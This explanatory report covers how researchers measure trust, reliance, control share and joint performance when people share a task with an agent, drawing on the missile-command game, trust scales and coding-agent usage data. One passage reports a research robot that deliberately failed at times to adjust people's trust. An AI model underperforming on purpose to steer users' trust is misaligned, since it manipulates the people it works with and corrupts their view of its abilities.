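# Measuring how trust, task performance and the division of control affect one another when people share a task with an agent

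## What trust, performance and the division of control mean in a shared task

Human-agent collaboration is work in which a person and an automated system pursue the same goal and divide control of the task. Pilots work this way with autopilots, and programmers with coding assistants. Researchers who study such work measure the person's trust in the system, how much control the person hands over and the quality of the joint result, and try to establish how each affects the others.

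*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small laboratory game that involves trust, performance and the division of control. Missiles fall towards a row of cities while a person and software share control of one crosshair. The software moves the crosshair towards a missile. The person can take over the steering at any moment, and only the person can fire. The crosshair's colour shows whether the person, the software or neither is moving it.

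The aiming software is the *agent*, a term that covers any automated system that acts on the shared task, from an autopilot to a language model that edits code. An agent's *reliability* is how often it performs correctly when it works alone. The researchers measured this by running their agents through the game without a player, and they tuned some to hit about 70% of the missiles and others about 30%. The agents also differed in *predictability*. If an agent always aims too high and to the left, a player can foresee its errors and correct them, which is much harder to do when the errors are scattered.

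*Team performance* is the score the person and the agent achieve together, such as the fraction of incoming missiles they destroy. Each person also played a session without an agent, and their score in that session is their *solo baseline*.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of leaving the crosshair with the agent. *Control share* measures the division of control as the fraction of the task that the person, or the agent, controls. The game logs the seconds in which the person moves the crosshair, so someone who steers for 30 seconds of a 90-second round has a control share of one third. The agent's share may be less than the other two thirds, since at some moments nobody steers. The choice of unit matters because two reasonable measures of control can give opposite results, as can happen with coding agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*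 reports that Anthropic found experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer single steps but interrupt the agent more often. They have taken back some control if it is measured by interruptions, even though the drop in approvals suggests they have given it up.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Trust is an attitude the player holds, so logs don't record it. A widely used definition comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter, because a player who was certain the agent would hit every missile would not need to trust it, and one with nothing to lose would not care whether it did. Players are not very vulnerable in a game, where the worst outcome is the loss of a simulated city, so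 results from games may not carry over to cockpits.

Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of vulnerability that follows from acting. Lee and See organise these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and trust doesn't always lead to reliance. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on *self-confidence*, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the agent. If researchers called reliance "trust", their measure of trust would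 include the effects of all these other factors.

The gap between attitude and behaviour also appears in work on AI systems. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Those who found it more demanding to monitor their agents agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. Each of those approvals would count as reliance in a log, but they may result more from fatigue than from trust, and a survey of this kind cannot separate the two.

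*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats readiness to take back control as another distinct concept. A driver may delegate willingly but be unable to resume driving, or may distrust the automation but be able to step in. A single trust rating can also hide differences between functions, because a driver might trust an assistant's directions but not its steering.

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it; *calibration* is how well trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential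 benefit. In the missile game, an overtrusting player leaves the crosshair to an agent that misses 70% of its targets. A distrusting player keeps pulling the crosshair away from an agent that aims better than the player does, and so spends more effort and loses more cities.

### The circle of influence

Trust changes while people work. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. In a shared task, the agent's performance affects the person's trust, which affects how much control the person cedes. The division of control then affects the team's performance, and the person judges the agent by that result, so trust rises or falls before the next round.

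Low trust can sustain itself, because a person who distrusts the agent takes over and then sees little of what it would have done, so trust has no chance to recover. This problem is worst when the agent carries out actions, as an automatic pump controller does, because nobody can watch it work without relying on it. When a system only highlights possible targets, people who don't rely on it can still see what it highlights. High trust can also sustain itself, since people monitor a trusted agent less closely and may miss its occasional faults. Lee and See suggest that two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust could therefore end up with one leaving the automation running and the other in full manual control.

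Trust in an agent can depend on how people divide the credit for the team's result, and it also responds to events that don't affect that result. At the end of a session in the missile game, players see how many missiles the team hit and missed. A skilled player who corrects a poor agent will get a good score, and may give the agent some of the credit. In their 1996 paper *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on how the whole system performed.

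*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) simulates a similar loop. Simulated people gain or lose trust as a robot succeeds or fails, and their trust affects how willing they are to work with it. Workload adds stress, which lowers their own performance. The model can show what would follow if every link held, but the links are assumptions, and evidence for each one has to come from studies of people doing tasks.

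### Separate effects, and why one correlation cannot stand for them

Each link in the circle is a claim about cause and effect, and a study might set out to estimate any of them.

| Effect | What it would mean in the missile game |
|---|---|
| Reliability on trust | People trust an agent that hits 70% of missiles alone more than one that hits 30% |
| Trust on control ceded | With the same agent, a person steers for fewer seconds after coming to trust it more |
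| Control ceded on team performance | With the same person and agent, the team hits more missiles, or fewer, when the person steers less |
| Team performance on later trust | After a good round, the person trusts the same agent more in the next one |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A single correlation, say between trust ratings and team scores, cannot show how trust, performance and the division of control affect one another. Suppose that half the rounds use the 70% agent and half use the 30% agent. People trust the better agent more, and teams score higher with it, so trust and score rise together across the rounds. They would do so even if trust had no influence on how people steered. Reliability is a *confounder* here, a third factor that influences both quantities and so makes them vary together.

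Opposite effects can also cancel out. A player who hits half of the missiles alone gains roughly 20 percentage points by handing the crosshair over completely to the 70% agent, and loses roughly 20 by handing it over to the 30% agent. Pooling the results for both agents makes it seem that ceding control has no effect, although it has a large effect with each agent.

A correlation between trust and control does not show which affects the other. People who trust the agent may leave it more control, or people who leave it more control may come to trust it because they have seen it work.

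An experiment by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, illustrates how weak the links between trust, performance and control can be. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same coding agent on the same exercise for 30 minutes. The exercise was to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Participants rated their trust beforehand. The researchers used the recordings to score how much of the decision-making each person had kept, and they graded the finished work for completeness and validity.

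Trust had no significant correlation with either grade, though people who trusted the agent more were more confident in what they had produced (0.68). People who were observed to keep more control finished less of the task (−0.59) but understood the result better (0.73). A researcher who had recorded only one of these outcomes might have concluded that delegation helps, if it was completeness, or hurts, if it was understanding. How much people said they delegate was also a poor guide to how much they did.

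Ma and colleagues studied only twenty people and call their findings hypothesis-generating. In a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant at the usual threshold, so they could easily have missed a modest link between trust and quality. Trust and expertise were also positively correlated (0.51), which makes it hard to attribute an effect to either one alone.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product could each explain the increase. Usage records alone do not show how much each contributes, even when they cover many sessions.

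### From supervisory control to a shared crosshair

Research on these questions grew out of the study of supervisory control, in which automation runs a process and a person oversees it. In a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the engineer Thomas Sheridan breaks the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Sheridan had argued in 1975 that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. In the 1980s Muir warned that decision makers may reject an aid they do not trust, however sophisticated it is.

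In the 1990s, researchers tested this in simulated industrial plants. Muir and Moray compared operators' ratings of trust with their use of the automation, and Lee and Moray tracked trust and control over time. Lee and See later combined this work with research on trust between people.

Much of the later work used turn-based tasks, as Daronnat and colleagues noted in 2021. For example, an agent marks a suitcase in an X-ray image as suspicious, and the person accepts or rejects the advice. Each turn gives the person time to think and the researcher one distinct decision to record. In contrast, when a driver parks a semi-autonomous car, control passes back and forth continuously, and stopping the car to ask about trust would disturb what is being studied.

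In *Human-Agent Collaborations*, a short paper for a workshop at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2019) at the University of Strathclyde set out to quantify the relationship between trust, performance and control in real time. They argued that the questionnaires researchers usually give before or after a task are subjective, are not specific to the task and measure trust at only one moment. They proposed to infer trust from what people do while they play. They reasoned that trust is related to performance, and that performance depends on how the person and the agent negotiate control, so the person's behaviour in that negotiation should provide information about trust.

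Their instrument was an early version of the missile game, modelled on Atari's 1980 *Missile Command*. The agents differed in systematic bias, a constant error in one direction, and in variance, the scatter of their aim. Participants would first play alone and then with the agents, while the software counted how often they corrected an agent's aim. The group kept questionnaires for comparison. They wanted to know whether people's opinion of an agent matches its performance and, if so, whether people rely more on the best agents. They also asked whether people make more or less effort with the agents they trust most than when playing alone.

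The paper set out a plan and reported no results. Daronnat (2021) later carried out the programme in four experiments, described in *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*.

The reasoning behind the plan has weak spots. Its premise that trust goes with performance came from psychology, supported by a meta-analysis of trust and job performance, and may not apply to software. Corrections are also an ambiguous sign of trust, because an agent that misses more often gives the player more to correct, whatever the player thinks of it. The most serious problem is that anyone who uses corrections to measure trust cannot then test whether trust changes how much control people keep, because the same count would measure both. That test needs a measure of trust that does not depend on the steering, and in the Strathclyde design only the questionnaires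 could provide one.

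## Measuring trust and the division of control separately

A study of whether trust changes the division of control must measure the two independently. The division of control can be measured from what the person and the agent did with the task. Trust must be measured from something else, or the study will only compare a thing with itself. Control is easier to measure because software can log what people do, but what to log depends on how the person and the agent share the task.

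### Measuring control

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes trading control from sharing it. A person and a computer trade control when only one of them is responsible for a function at any moment and they swap from time to time. They share control when both work on the same function at once. Airline pilots trade control with automation during a flight. They usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at take-off, may leave vertical navigation to automation during the climb, often hand over both while cruising, and may take either one back for the descent.

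The natural measure for this kind of switching is the share of time the person is in control, as in the missile game. Researchers should calculate it separately for each function, because an average can hide differences in how people divide the work. If one pilot flies only the lateral part for a whole flight and another flies both parts for half of it, both average 50%. Share of time also weights all moments equally, however critical they are.

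Other agents act by default, and the person overrides them when something looks wrong. For these agents, researchers often count interventions per minute. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review that lists thirty measures, describes intervention as the behavioural opposite of reliance. It cites Lee and Moray's suggestion that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching, so someone who takes over must distrust the agent enough to overcome that reluctance. However, a count gives a half-second nudge the same weight as a minute of full manual control.

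Some systems blend the two inputs. Inagaki's examples include a lane-keeping system that detects the white lines on the road and adds torque to the steering, and aircraft in which the pilot can add force to the autopilot's manoeuvre. A simple model of blending is

u = w·u_human + (1 − w)·u_agent

where u_human and u_agent are the two commands, u is the command the machine carries out, and w is the person's weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose the person steers 10 degrees left, the agent steers 2 degrees right, and w is 0.25. Counting right as positive, the result is 0.25 × (−10) + 0.75 × 2 = −1, or one degree left. A researcher who has logged all three signals can also work backwards, since w = (u − u_agent) / (u_human − u_agent), which here is −3 / −12 = 0.25. When the two commands are equal, the denominator is zero and the log contains no information about w.

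The weight is an awkward measure of what a person chose. It reflects the person's choice only if they can change it, say with a dial; if the designer fixed it at 0.5, it reflects the designer's choice. People can also work around a fixed weight. With w at 0.5, a driver who wants 4 degrees while the agent commands 0 can turn the wheel by 8 to get 4. Even doing nothing has an effect under this formula, because a human command of zero halves the agent's command. Recording the gap between the two commands as well therefore helps, because it shows how hard the person was working against the agent.

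Many language-model agents propose a step and wait for approval. This arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, which Inagaki reproduces. At level 4 the computer only suggests an action. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

The share of steps a person approves is a poor measure of control, since a careful reviewer of a good agent will approve nearly everything. The share approved unread is a better measure, but the researcher has to define "unread". One possible rule counts an approval as unread if it came faster than anyone could have read the text, but this misses people who look at the screen for a minute without following it. Control is even harder to measure at level 6, because the record is the same whether the person consented or had left the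 room.

Finally, people can hand over whole subtasks. Inagaki calls this partitioning and gives the example of a driver who steers while the computer controls the speed. The measure is the share of subtasks delegated, which depends on how many subtasks the researcher divides the task into. The driver has delegated half of the driving if steering and speed are the only subtasks, but a third if the researcher adds navigation and the driver keeps it. The measure also gives a trivial subtask the same weight as a vital one.

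The log should record who started each change of control and why, whatever the unit. In one of Inagaki's examples, pilots have set up an automatic landing when strong winds force the air traffic controller to send them to a runway without equipment for automatic landings. They disengage the autopilot and fly by hand, so their share of control jumps to 100%, although their trust in the autopilot may not have changed. Similarly, the control share alone does not distinguish a person who complies with the system's prompt to hand over a task from one who delegates it unprompted.

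### One log, two answers

Take an invented 90-second round of the missile game in which the agent steers except when the person takes over.

| | First 45 seconds | Last 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| When the person steers (seconds into the round) | 3–5, 10–12, 17–19, 25–27, 32–34, 40–42 | 50–77 |
| Seconds of manual steering | 12 | 27 |
| Person's share of time | 27% | 60% |
| Interventions | 6 | 1 |
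| Interventions per minute | 8 | 1.3 |

The person took back control as the round went on if control is measured by share of time, but increasingly left the agent alone if it is measured by interventions per minute. Both calculations are correct. Share of time is probably the better measure for studying how the division of control affects the score, because it shows who was aiming for how long. The count better indicates how often the agent did something the person would not accept, but it also depends on how the researcher groups takeovers. Treating those no more than five seconds apart as one reduces the six interventions in the first half to three. The averages for the whole round, 43% and 4.7 per minute, describe neither half well.

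Neither measure captures attention. Two players who never touch the stick both have a control share of zero, even if one follows every missile with a thumb ready and the other is reading messages. They would fare very differently if the agent failed. Kohn and colleagues list several ways to look for this difference, such as measuring how often people detect the automation's failures, how often they double-check its work, and where they look. Some experiments penalize checking, in one case by 30 seconds, so that people have a reason not to check everything. Reaction times may also show the difference, since a trusting operator should respond more slowly to an alarm, but the evidence is mixed.

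Turn-based tasks are easier to score, but the rate at which a person agrees with the agent can overstate the influence of its advice. Suppose a security officer judges 20 X-ray images, sees the agent's advice on each and ends up agreeing with it on 16, or 80%. If the officer had already reached the same verdict alone on 12 of the images, only the other eight tested whether the advice influenced the officer, who switched to the agent's verdict on four of them. Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers measure compliance only in cases where the person and the agent initially disagree, which here gives 50%. This measure requires the person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

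A real-time task has no such list of decisions. A player who leaves the crosshair alone for ten seconds may have decided to, or may have been looking at another missile. Daronnat suggests two ways to measure reliance. When the agent's help comes as explicit feedback, the measure is how likely people are to adopt it. When both the person and the agent can make the decisions, it is how much the person corrects the agent. The missile game uses the second measure.

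Results from tasks with a decision aid may not transfer to tasks with an autonomous system, or vice versa. Someone who distrusts a decision aid can ignore its advice, whereas someone who distrusts an autonomous system must decide whether to take over completely. Kohn and colleagues think these may be different decision processes, in which case rates of compliance and takeover could not be compared.

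### Asking people how much they trust the agent

Trust is an attitude, so most researchers measure it by asking people about it. Kohn and colleagues found that the most common method is a scale the researchers made up themselves, usually a single question about how much the person trusts the system. The most frequently used published scale is a checklist of 12 statements by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". To get one score, the researcher reverses the ratings of the distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all 12 ratings.

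The checklist is popular despite doubts about how it was built. Its designers collected words that people associate with trust, grouped them statistically and turned the groups into statements. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales (2025) point out that the designers did not report how they got from words to statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements as items. They also call the statistical analysis non-standard. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, examined whether the checklist itself biases the answers, and Kohn and colleagues list a positivity bias among its known weaknesses. A constant upward bias would do little harm in a comparison of two agents, but it matters more for a claim that people trust an agent too much.

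The checklist has since done better in tests than its origins would suggest. For *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had 270 people each read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan, that performed either well or badly. Another 270 read about systems that differed in integrity. In every comparison, people scored the better system at least 1.5 standard deviations higher. People who were generally more inclined to trust machines also gave higher scores, though less consistently when the systems performed badly. Scores were mostly unrelated to people's tendency to trust other people. Models that included the trust score explained over 70% of the variation in whether people intended to use the system.

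The study's design makes that last figure less impressive. Participants stated their intentions straight after rating their trust, on a similar seven-point scale, so some of the overlap may come from answering similar questions in a similar way. They had also only read about the systems, not used them. McGrath and colleagues say that intentions are not behaviour and recommend tests on actual use.

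Twelve items are also too many to ask in the middle of a task, so the same researchers cut the checklist to three, which cover the person's confidence in the assistant, the assistant's reliability and whether the person can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the long one. It also detected differences in integrity, although none of its items mentions integrity.

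One of the three items is a judgement of reliability, so in a study of how an agent's reliability affects trust, part of the effect is built into the scale. Kohn and colleagues caution against measuring trust solely by asking how competent the automation is. Researchers could guard against this by reporting the three items separately and checking whether the result holds without the reliability item.

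Researchers also disagree about whether the checklist measures one thing or two. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. McGrath and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items people answer alike, and found two groups that roughly match the trust and distrust statements. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues had 1,485 people observe trustworthy and untrustworthy AI in a preregistered experiment (one whose plan they had filed in advance). They found a similar result for a trust questionnaire and argue that trust and distrust are distinct. But people tend to answer negatively worded statements differently whatever the topic, and Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, think this could explain the second group.

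The question matters for measuring control because whether people take over from the agent might depend more on active distrust than on a lack of trust. Studies of takeovers therefore have good reason to report the checklist's two sub-scores alongside the total, which is easy to do.

Researchers often alter published scales by dropping items or changing the wording. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian checklist, warns that such changes can easily undermine the validity of an established measure. Walker and colleagues advise keeping the original wording where possible. Some changes are hard to avoid. McGrath and colleagues, for example, replaced "the system" with "the AI assistant". They could defend the change because they tested the new version, but most people who adapt a scale for one experiment do not test it.

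### Single questions and the timing of ratings

There is good precedent for measuring trust with a single question. Muir and Moray asked operators to rate their trust on a 100-point scale and then their confidence in that rating, though most later researchers dropped the confidence question. Lee and Moray asked about the predictability and dependability of a pump controller, and about people's faith and trust in it. The answers on predictability and dependability followed the same pattern as the answers on trust, and many later researchers kept only the trust question.

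A single item takes seconds to answer, and in some fields it predicts outcomes about as well as the full scale it came from. But researchers cannot check its answer against those to other items, so they cannot tell a careless click from a considered answer. Walker and colleagues would use a single item only when there is no alternative. Kohn and colleagues accept single items more readily, provided that the item comes from an established scale and the researchers cite it.

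The main argument for using a single question is that researchers can repeat it during a session. A rating at the end depends on memory, and people remember the beginning and end of an experience better than its middle. Suppose someone's trust is 70 out of 100 for 20 seconds, drops to 30 for 30 seconds after a failure, and returns to 70 for the last 40 seconds. Their average trust over the session is about 57, but they might well rate it 70 afterwards.

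*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) compared trust ratings taken during a run with the usual rating taken afterwards. Drops in reliability early in the run reduced trust at the time, but the ratings taken afterwards masked the loss. Trust also showed inertia. When the robot gave feedback about its own confidence, people changed how they allocated control, independently of their trust. A researcher who had recorded only the allocation and treated it as a measure of trust would have reported a change in trust that the ratings do not support.

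Repeated questions interrupt the task, which can change how people do it and make them perform worse. One remedy is to ask less each time. In a method that Kohn and colleagues call dynamic reporting, people indicate only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last report. This is quick, but it doesn't show how much trust has changed, and the researcher needs the whole sequence to interpret any one answer.

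Another remedy is to let people choose when to rate their trust. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) gave 65 people commanding a robot arm in a simulated space station a single trust scale they could use at any time, then modelled what determined when they gave a rating. The timing matters because a period without ratings may mean that trust was steady or that people were too busy to rate it, and busy periods are often when control changes hands.

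### Stakes and eye movements

People can also show trust through behaviour unrelated to the controls. In the standard trust game from economics, a participant receives money and may send some to a partner, knowing that the amount sent may triple. The participant profits only if the partner returns more than the participant sent, so researchers use the amount sent as a measure of trust. Automation researchers usually run the game separately from the main task, after people have worked with the agent for a while.

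In *Using Trust to Determine User Decision Making & Task Outcome*, Herse and colleagues (2021) adapted the game for a task that people carried out with an agent's help. After two pilot studies, they found in their main study that an initial measure of trust from the game significantly predicted the outcome of the task. They took this measure at the start, so how the task went could not have affected it.

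The game is an imperfect measure of trust in an agent because how much people send depends partly on how they feel about gambling. Software has no use for money, so it is also unclear what participants imagine the agent will do with the stake. Someone might doubt an agent's generosity but be confident in its aim. The prediction also doesn't show that trust improved the result, because people who send more may differ in other ways that affect how they do the task.

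Eye tracking requires no questions or stakes. Researchers usually measure how often and for how long people look at the part of the display that shows the automation's work. People who look more are monitoring more, which researchers take as a sign of lower trust. According to Walker and colleagues, Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between drivers' single-item trust ratings and how often they monitored an automated car. Kohn and colleagues consider gaze the best-established physiological measure, but report inconsistent results for measures based on the pattern of eye movements rather than looking time. They advise against using skin conductance or heart rate as a main measure of trust, because both respond to stress and workload in general.

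Gaze measures trust best when the automation has its own area of the screen and the person has another job elsewhere. A driver reading a tablet who glances at the road is probably checking on the car. In the missile game, a player looks at the crosshair both to check the agent's aim and to decide when to fire, so looking time would be a poor measure of trust.

Gaze is also hard to classify, because monitoring could count as evidence of low trust or as part of the control the person has kept. Either choice is defensible, but a study that uses gaze to measure both trust and control will find a relationship between them simply because it has used the same data twice.

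### Whether behaviour can stand in for trust

Some researchers measure trust by what people do with the agent instead of asking for ratings, and they have strong practical reasons. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) describes self-report as too intrusive for applied settings, whereas people's choices between manual and automatic control, or their acceptance of advice, are available anyway. A log records every such choice, often many per minute, without interrupting people to ask about their trust. The approach rests on an idea that *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) describes in a review of this research: people who trust a system are more inclined to follow its recommendations, oversee it less and delegate decisions to it.

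The first objection to inferring trust from reliance is that reliance has other causes, such as workload and poor training. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) describes two people who make the same decision to rely on a system, although only one of them thinks it trustworthy. Kohn and colleagues call inferring trust from behaviour a prime example of psychology's inverse problem, which is working out what caused a behaviour from the behaviour itself. They sort measures by a model from organisational research that distinguishes trust, the willingness to take a risk, from actually taking one, and they class behavioural measures as risk-taking. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) notes that in studies that measured both, ratings and behaviour sometimes agree and sometimes diverge considerably.

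The more damaging objection is circularity, which was also the main problem with the Strathclyde plan to infer trust from corrections. Suppose a researcher defines a player's trust as the share of the round in which the player does not steer, and then tests whether trust affects how much the player steers. Trust is then one minus the share of the round in which the player steers, so the correlation between the two is exactly −1, even if every player steers at random. Because the definition guarantees this result, the study does not test whether trust affects steering.

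Milder versions of this problem are harder to spot. A researcher might measure trust by the number of corrections a person makes and control by the seconds they spend steering. Each correction takes time, so the two measures will tend to rise together however much the person trusts the agent. Team performance can cause the same problem. Some researchers have used it to measure trust when the automation never errs, so that the team's score depends largely on whether the person goes along with it. In a study of how trust affects performance, this would mean using one measurement for both the cause and the effect.

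Defenders can fairly reply that many of them want to predict what a person will do next, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the variable they estimate is really trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that helps people clear a table and estimates their trust, as a hidden variable, from the interaction. The robot moved low-risk objects first to build trust, and sometimes adjusted it by failing on purpose. The researchers tested the approach with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot, and report that it improved the team's performance over the long term. The robot could be just as useful if the hidden variable were partly comfort or habit, but a researcher studying whether trust causes people to hand over control needs to know whether the variable is trust.

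Researchers can also avoid the circularity, strictly speaking, by measuring the behaviour at a different time or in a different task. A trust game before the first round, or reliance in an earlier session, does not overlap with the steering it is supposed to explain. However, some people may be cautious about everything. They would send little money in the trust game and also keep control of the crosshair, and the resulting correlation would reflect general caution rather than trust in this particular agent.

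Critics who prefer ratings face a similar problem, because ratings may not be independent of behaviour either. In an earlier experiment on robots whose reliability dropped at different points, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Perhaps people who have just spent a round correcting an agent infer from their corrections that they don't trust it. A rating given after the round would then partly duplicate the control log.

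On balance, the critics' objections hold for causal questions but not for prediction. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing every behavioural measure with a more direct one, such as self-report, but few studies do so. To measure the effect of trust on control, researchers have to collect the trust rating before the behaviour it might explain occurs.

### What to decide before the first session

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to fix later, so a researcher needs to settle four things before collecting data.

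Researchers should choose a trust scale that fits the time available and what the study is meant to explain. The full Jian checklist suits the breaks between sessions, the three-item version suits the breaks between rounds, and a single item may be all that fits inside a round. Walker and colleagues advise researchers to decide whether to measure how trustworthy people think the system is, whether people intend to rely on it, whether they do rely on it, or all three, because each needs a different instrument.

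Walker and colleagues recommend identifying beforehand when trust might change and collecting ratings around those points. They also suggest considering a rating before or just after first contact with the system, since people arrive with expectations. They describe a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, ten times over two months. The drivers' trust rose steeply after the first session and levelled off after the fifth. A researcher who had taken only one rating, after the second drive, would have measured trust while it was still rising and could easily have mistaken the result for the drivers' settled view.

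Researchers can easily overlook what a trust rating refers to. "How much do you trust the system?" could refer to this agent, its aim, the game software or automation in general. In a session with several agents, people need to know which one the question is about. Someone using a coding assistant could be thinking of the underlying model, the product or only the change it has just proposed. Researchers should ask about trust in the same thing whose share of control they are measuring, so if the log covers steering, they should ask about steering.

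The last choice is the unit of control and the rules that go with it: how long an input must last to count as an intervention, how far apart two inputs must be to count separately, and how fast an approval must be to count as unread. In the invented log above, applying these rules halves the number of interventions in the first 45 seconds, and the choice between time and counts determines whether the person appears to have taken control back or given it up. A researcher who picks the unit after seeing the results can usually find one that fits the hypothesis.

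For the missile game, a reasonable plan would be to have players answer the three-item scale about the current agent's aiming before each round after the first, then log the share of that round's seconds in which they steer. The rating would then come before the steering, and neither measure would be used to calculate the other. Players' opinions would still depend partly on how they steered in the previous round, so the analysis would have to account for that earlier steering.

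## Scoring performance and working out what ceding control should do to it

A study that measures trust and control separately also needs three performance scores on the same task, for the person alone, the agent alone and the two together. The team's score by itself doesn't show whether each partner helped. Suppose a player and an agent together destroy 60% of the missiles, and the player alone destroys 50%. If the agent alone destroys 70%, it has helped the player, but the team would have done better without the player's steering. If the agent alone destroys only 30%, the team has done better than either could alone.

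Adding the control share to the team's score doesn't solve the problem. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) describes a maze in which an AI agent and a person each move a figure towards the same target. An agent that rarely involves the person may be failing to use a capable partner, or it may be right because the person has nothing to add. To tell which, the researcher must know what the agent can do alone and what the person could have contributed.

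People improve with practice, so if everyone plays alone first to set a baseline and then plays with the agent, the team's score includes improvement that the agent did not cause. Researchers can balance this out by having half the participants start with the agent. In the missile game only the person can fire, so measuring the agent's solo baseline requires an automatic trigger, and a badly timed trigger would lower the score of an agent that aims well.

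### Precision, recall and F1

All three scores must use the same measure, and the choice of measure can determine which partner looks better. Suppose 10 of 100 suitcases contain a banned item. A security officer flags 8 suitcases, 6 of them correctly. An agent flags 18, 9 of them correctly. The agent scores higher on the share of banned items found (90% against 60%), but the officer scores higher on the share of flags that are correct (75% against 50%).

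*Precision* is the share of flagged suitcases that contain a banned item. *Recall* is the share of banned items that the officer or agent finds. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low if either one is low.

| | Officer alone | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 94% | 90% |
| Precision | 6/8 = 0.75 | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| Recall | 6/10 = 0.60 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
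| F1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because banned items are rare. Someone who waved every suitcase through would also be right 90% of the time. The officer has a slightly higher F1 score, but F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and at an airport a missed weapon is much worse than a needless search. Recall is therefore more relevant, and the agent's recall is clearly higher.

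The missile game has a similar pair of scores. The share of incoming missiles destroyed is a form of recall, and the share of shots that hit is a form of precision. A player who fires constantly may have high recall but low precision.

### What the simplest model predicts

Suppose 100 missiles fall. The person aims at a fraction c of them and the agent aims at the rest, and neither affects how well the other does. If the person hits a fraction h of missiles alone and the agent hits a fraction a, the person destroys 100·c·h missiles and the agent 100·(1 − c)·a. Dividing the total by 100 gives the team's score:

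P = c·h + (1 − c)·a

This can be rewritten as P = a + c·(h − a), a straight line from the agent's score at c = 0 to the person's score at c = 1, with slope h − a. Ceding control therefore raises the score when the agent is better than the person, lowers it when the agent is worse and makes no difference when their scores are equal.

For a player who hits half of the missiles alone, the formula gives these scores:

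| | Player keeps 80% of control | Player keeps 20% of control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hits 70% alone | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 54% | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 66% |
| Agent hits 30% alone | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 46% | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 34% |

If players who trust the agent more also steer less, then among equally skilled players, trust will correlate positively with score when they play with the 70% agent and negatively when they play with the 30% agent. A researcher who tested only one of these agents could wrongly conclude that trust improves performance in general, or that it harms it.

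Differences in skill can also reverse the sign of the relationship between trust and score. Suppose a novice who hits 40% alone and an expert who hits 90% alone each share the task with the 70% agent. The novice trusts the agent, keeps 20% of control and scores 64%. The expert doesn't trust it, keeps 80% and scores 86%. The novice was still right to trust the agent, because keeping 80% of control would have lowered the novice's score to 46%. Without a solo baseline for each person, trust would look harmful here.

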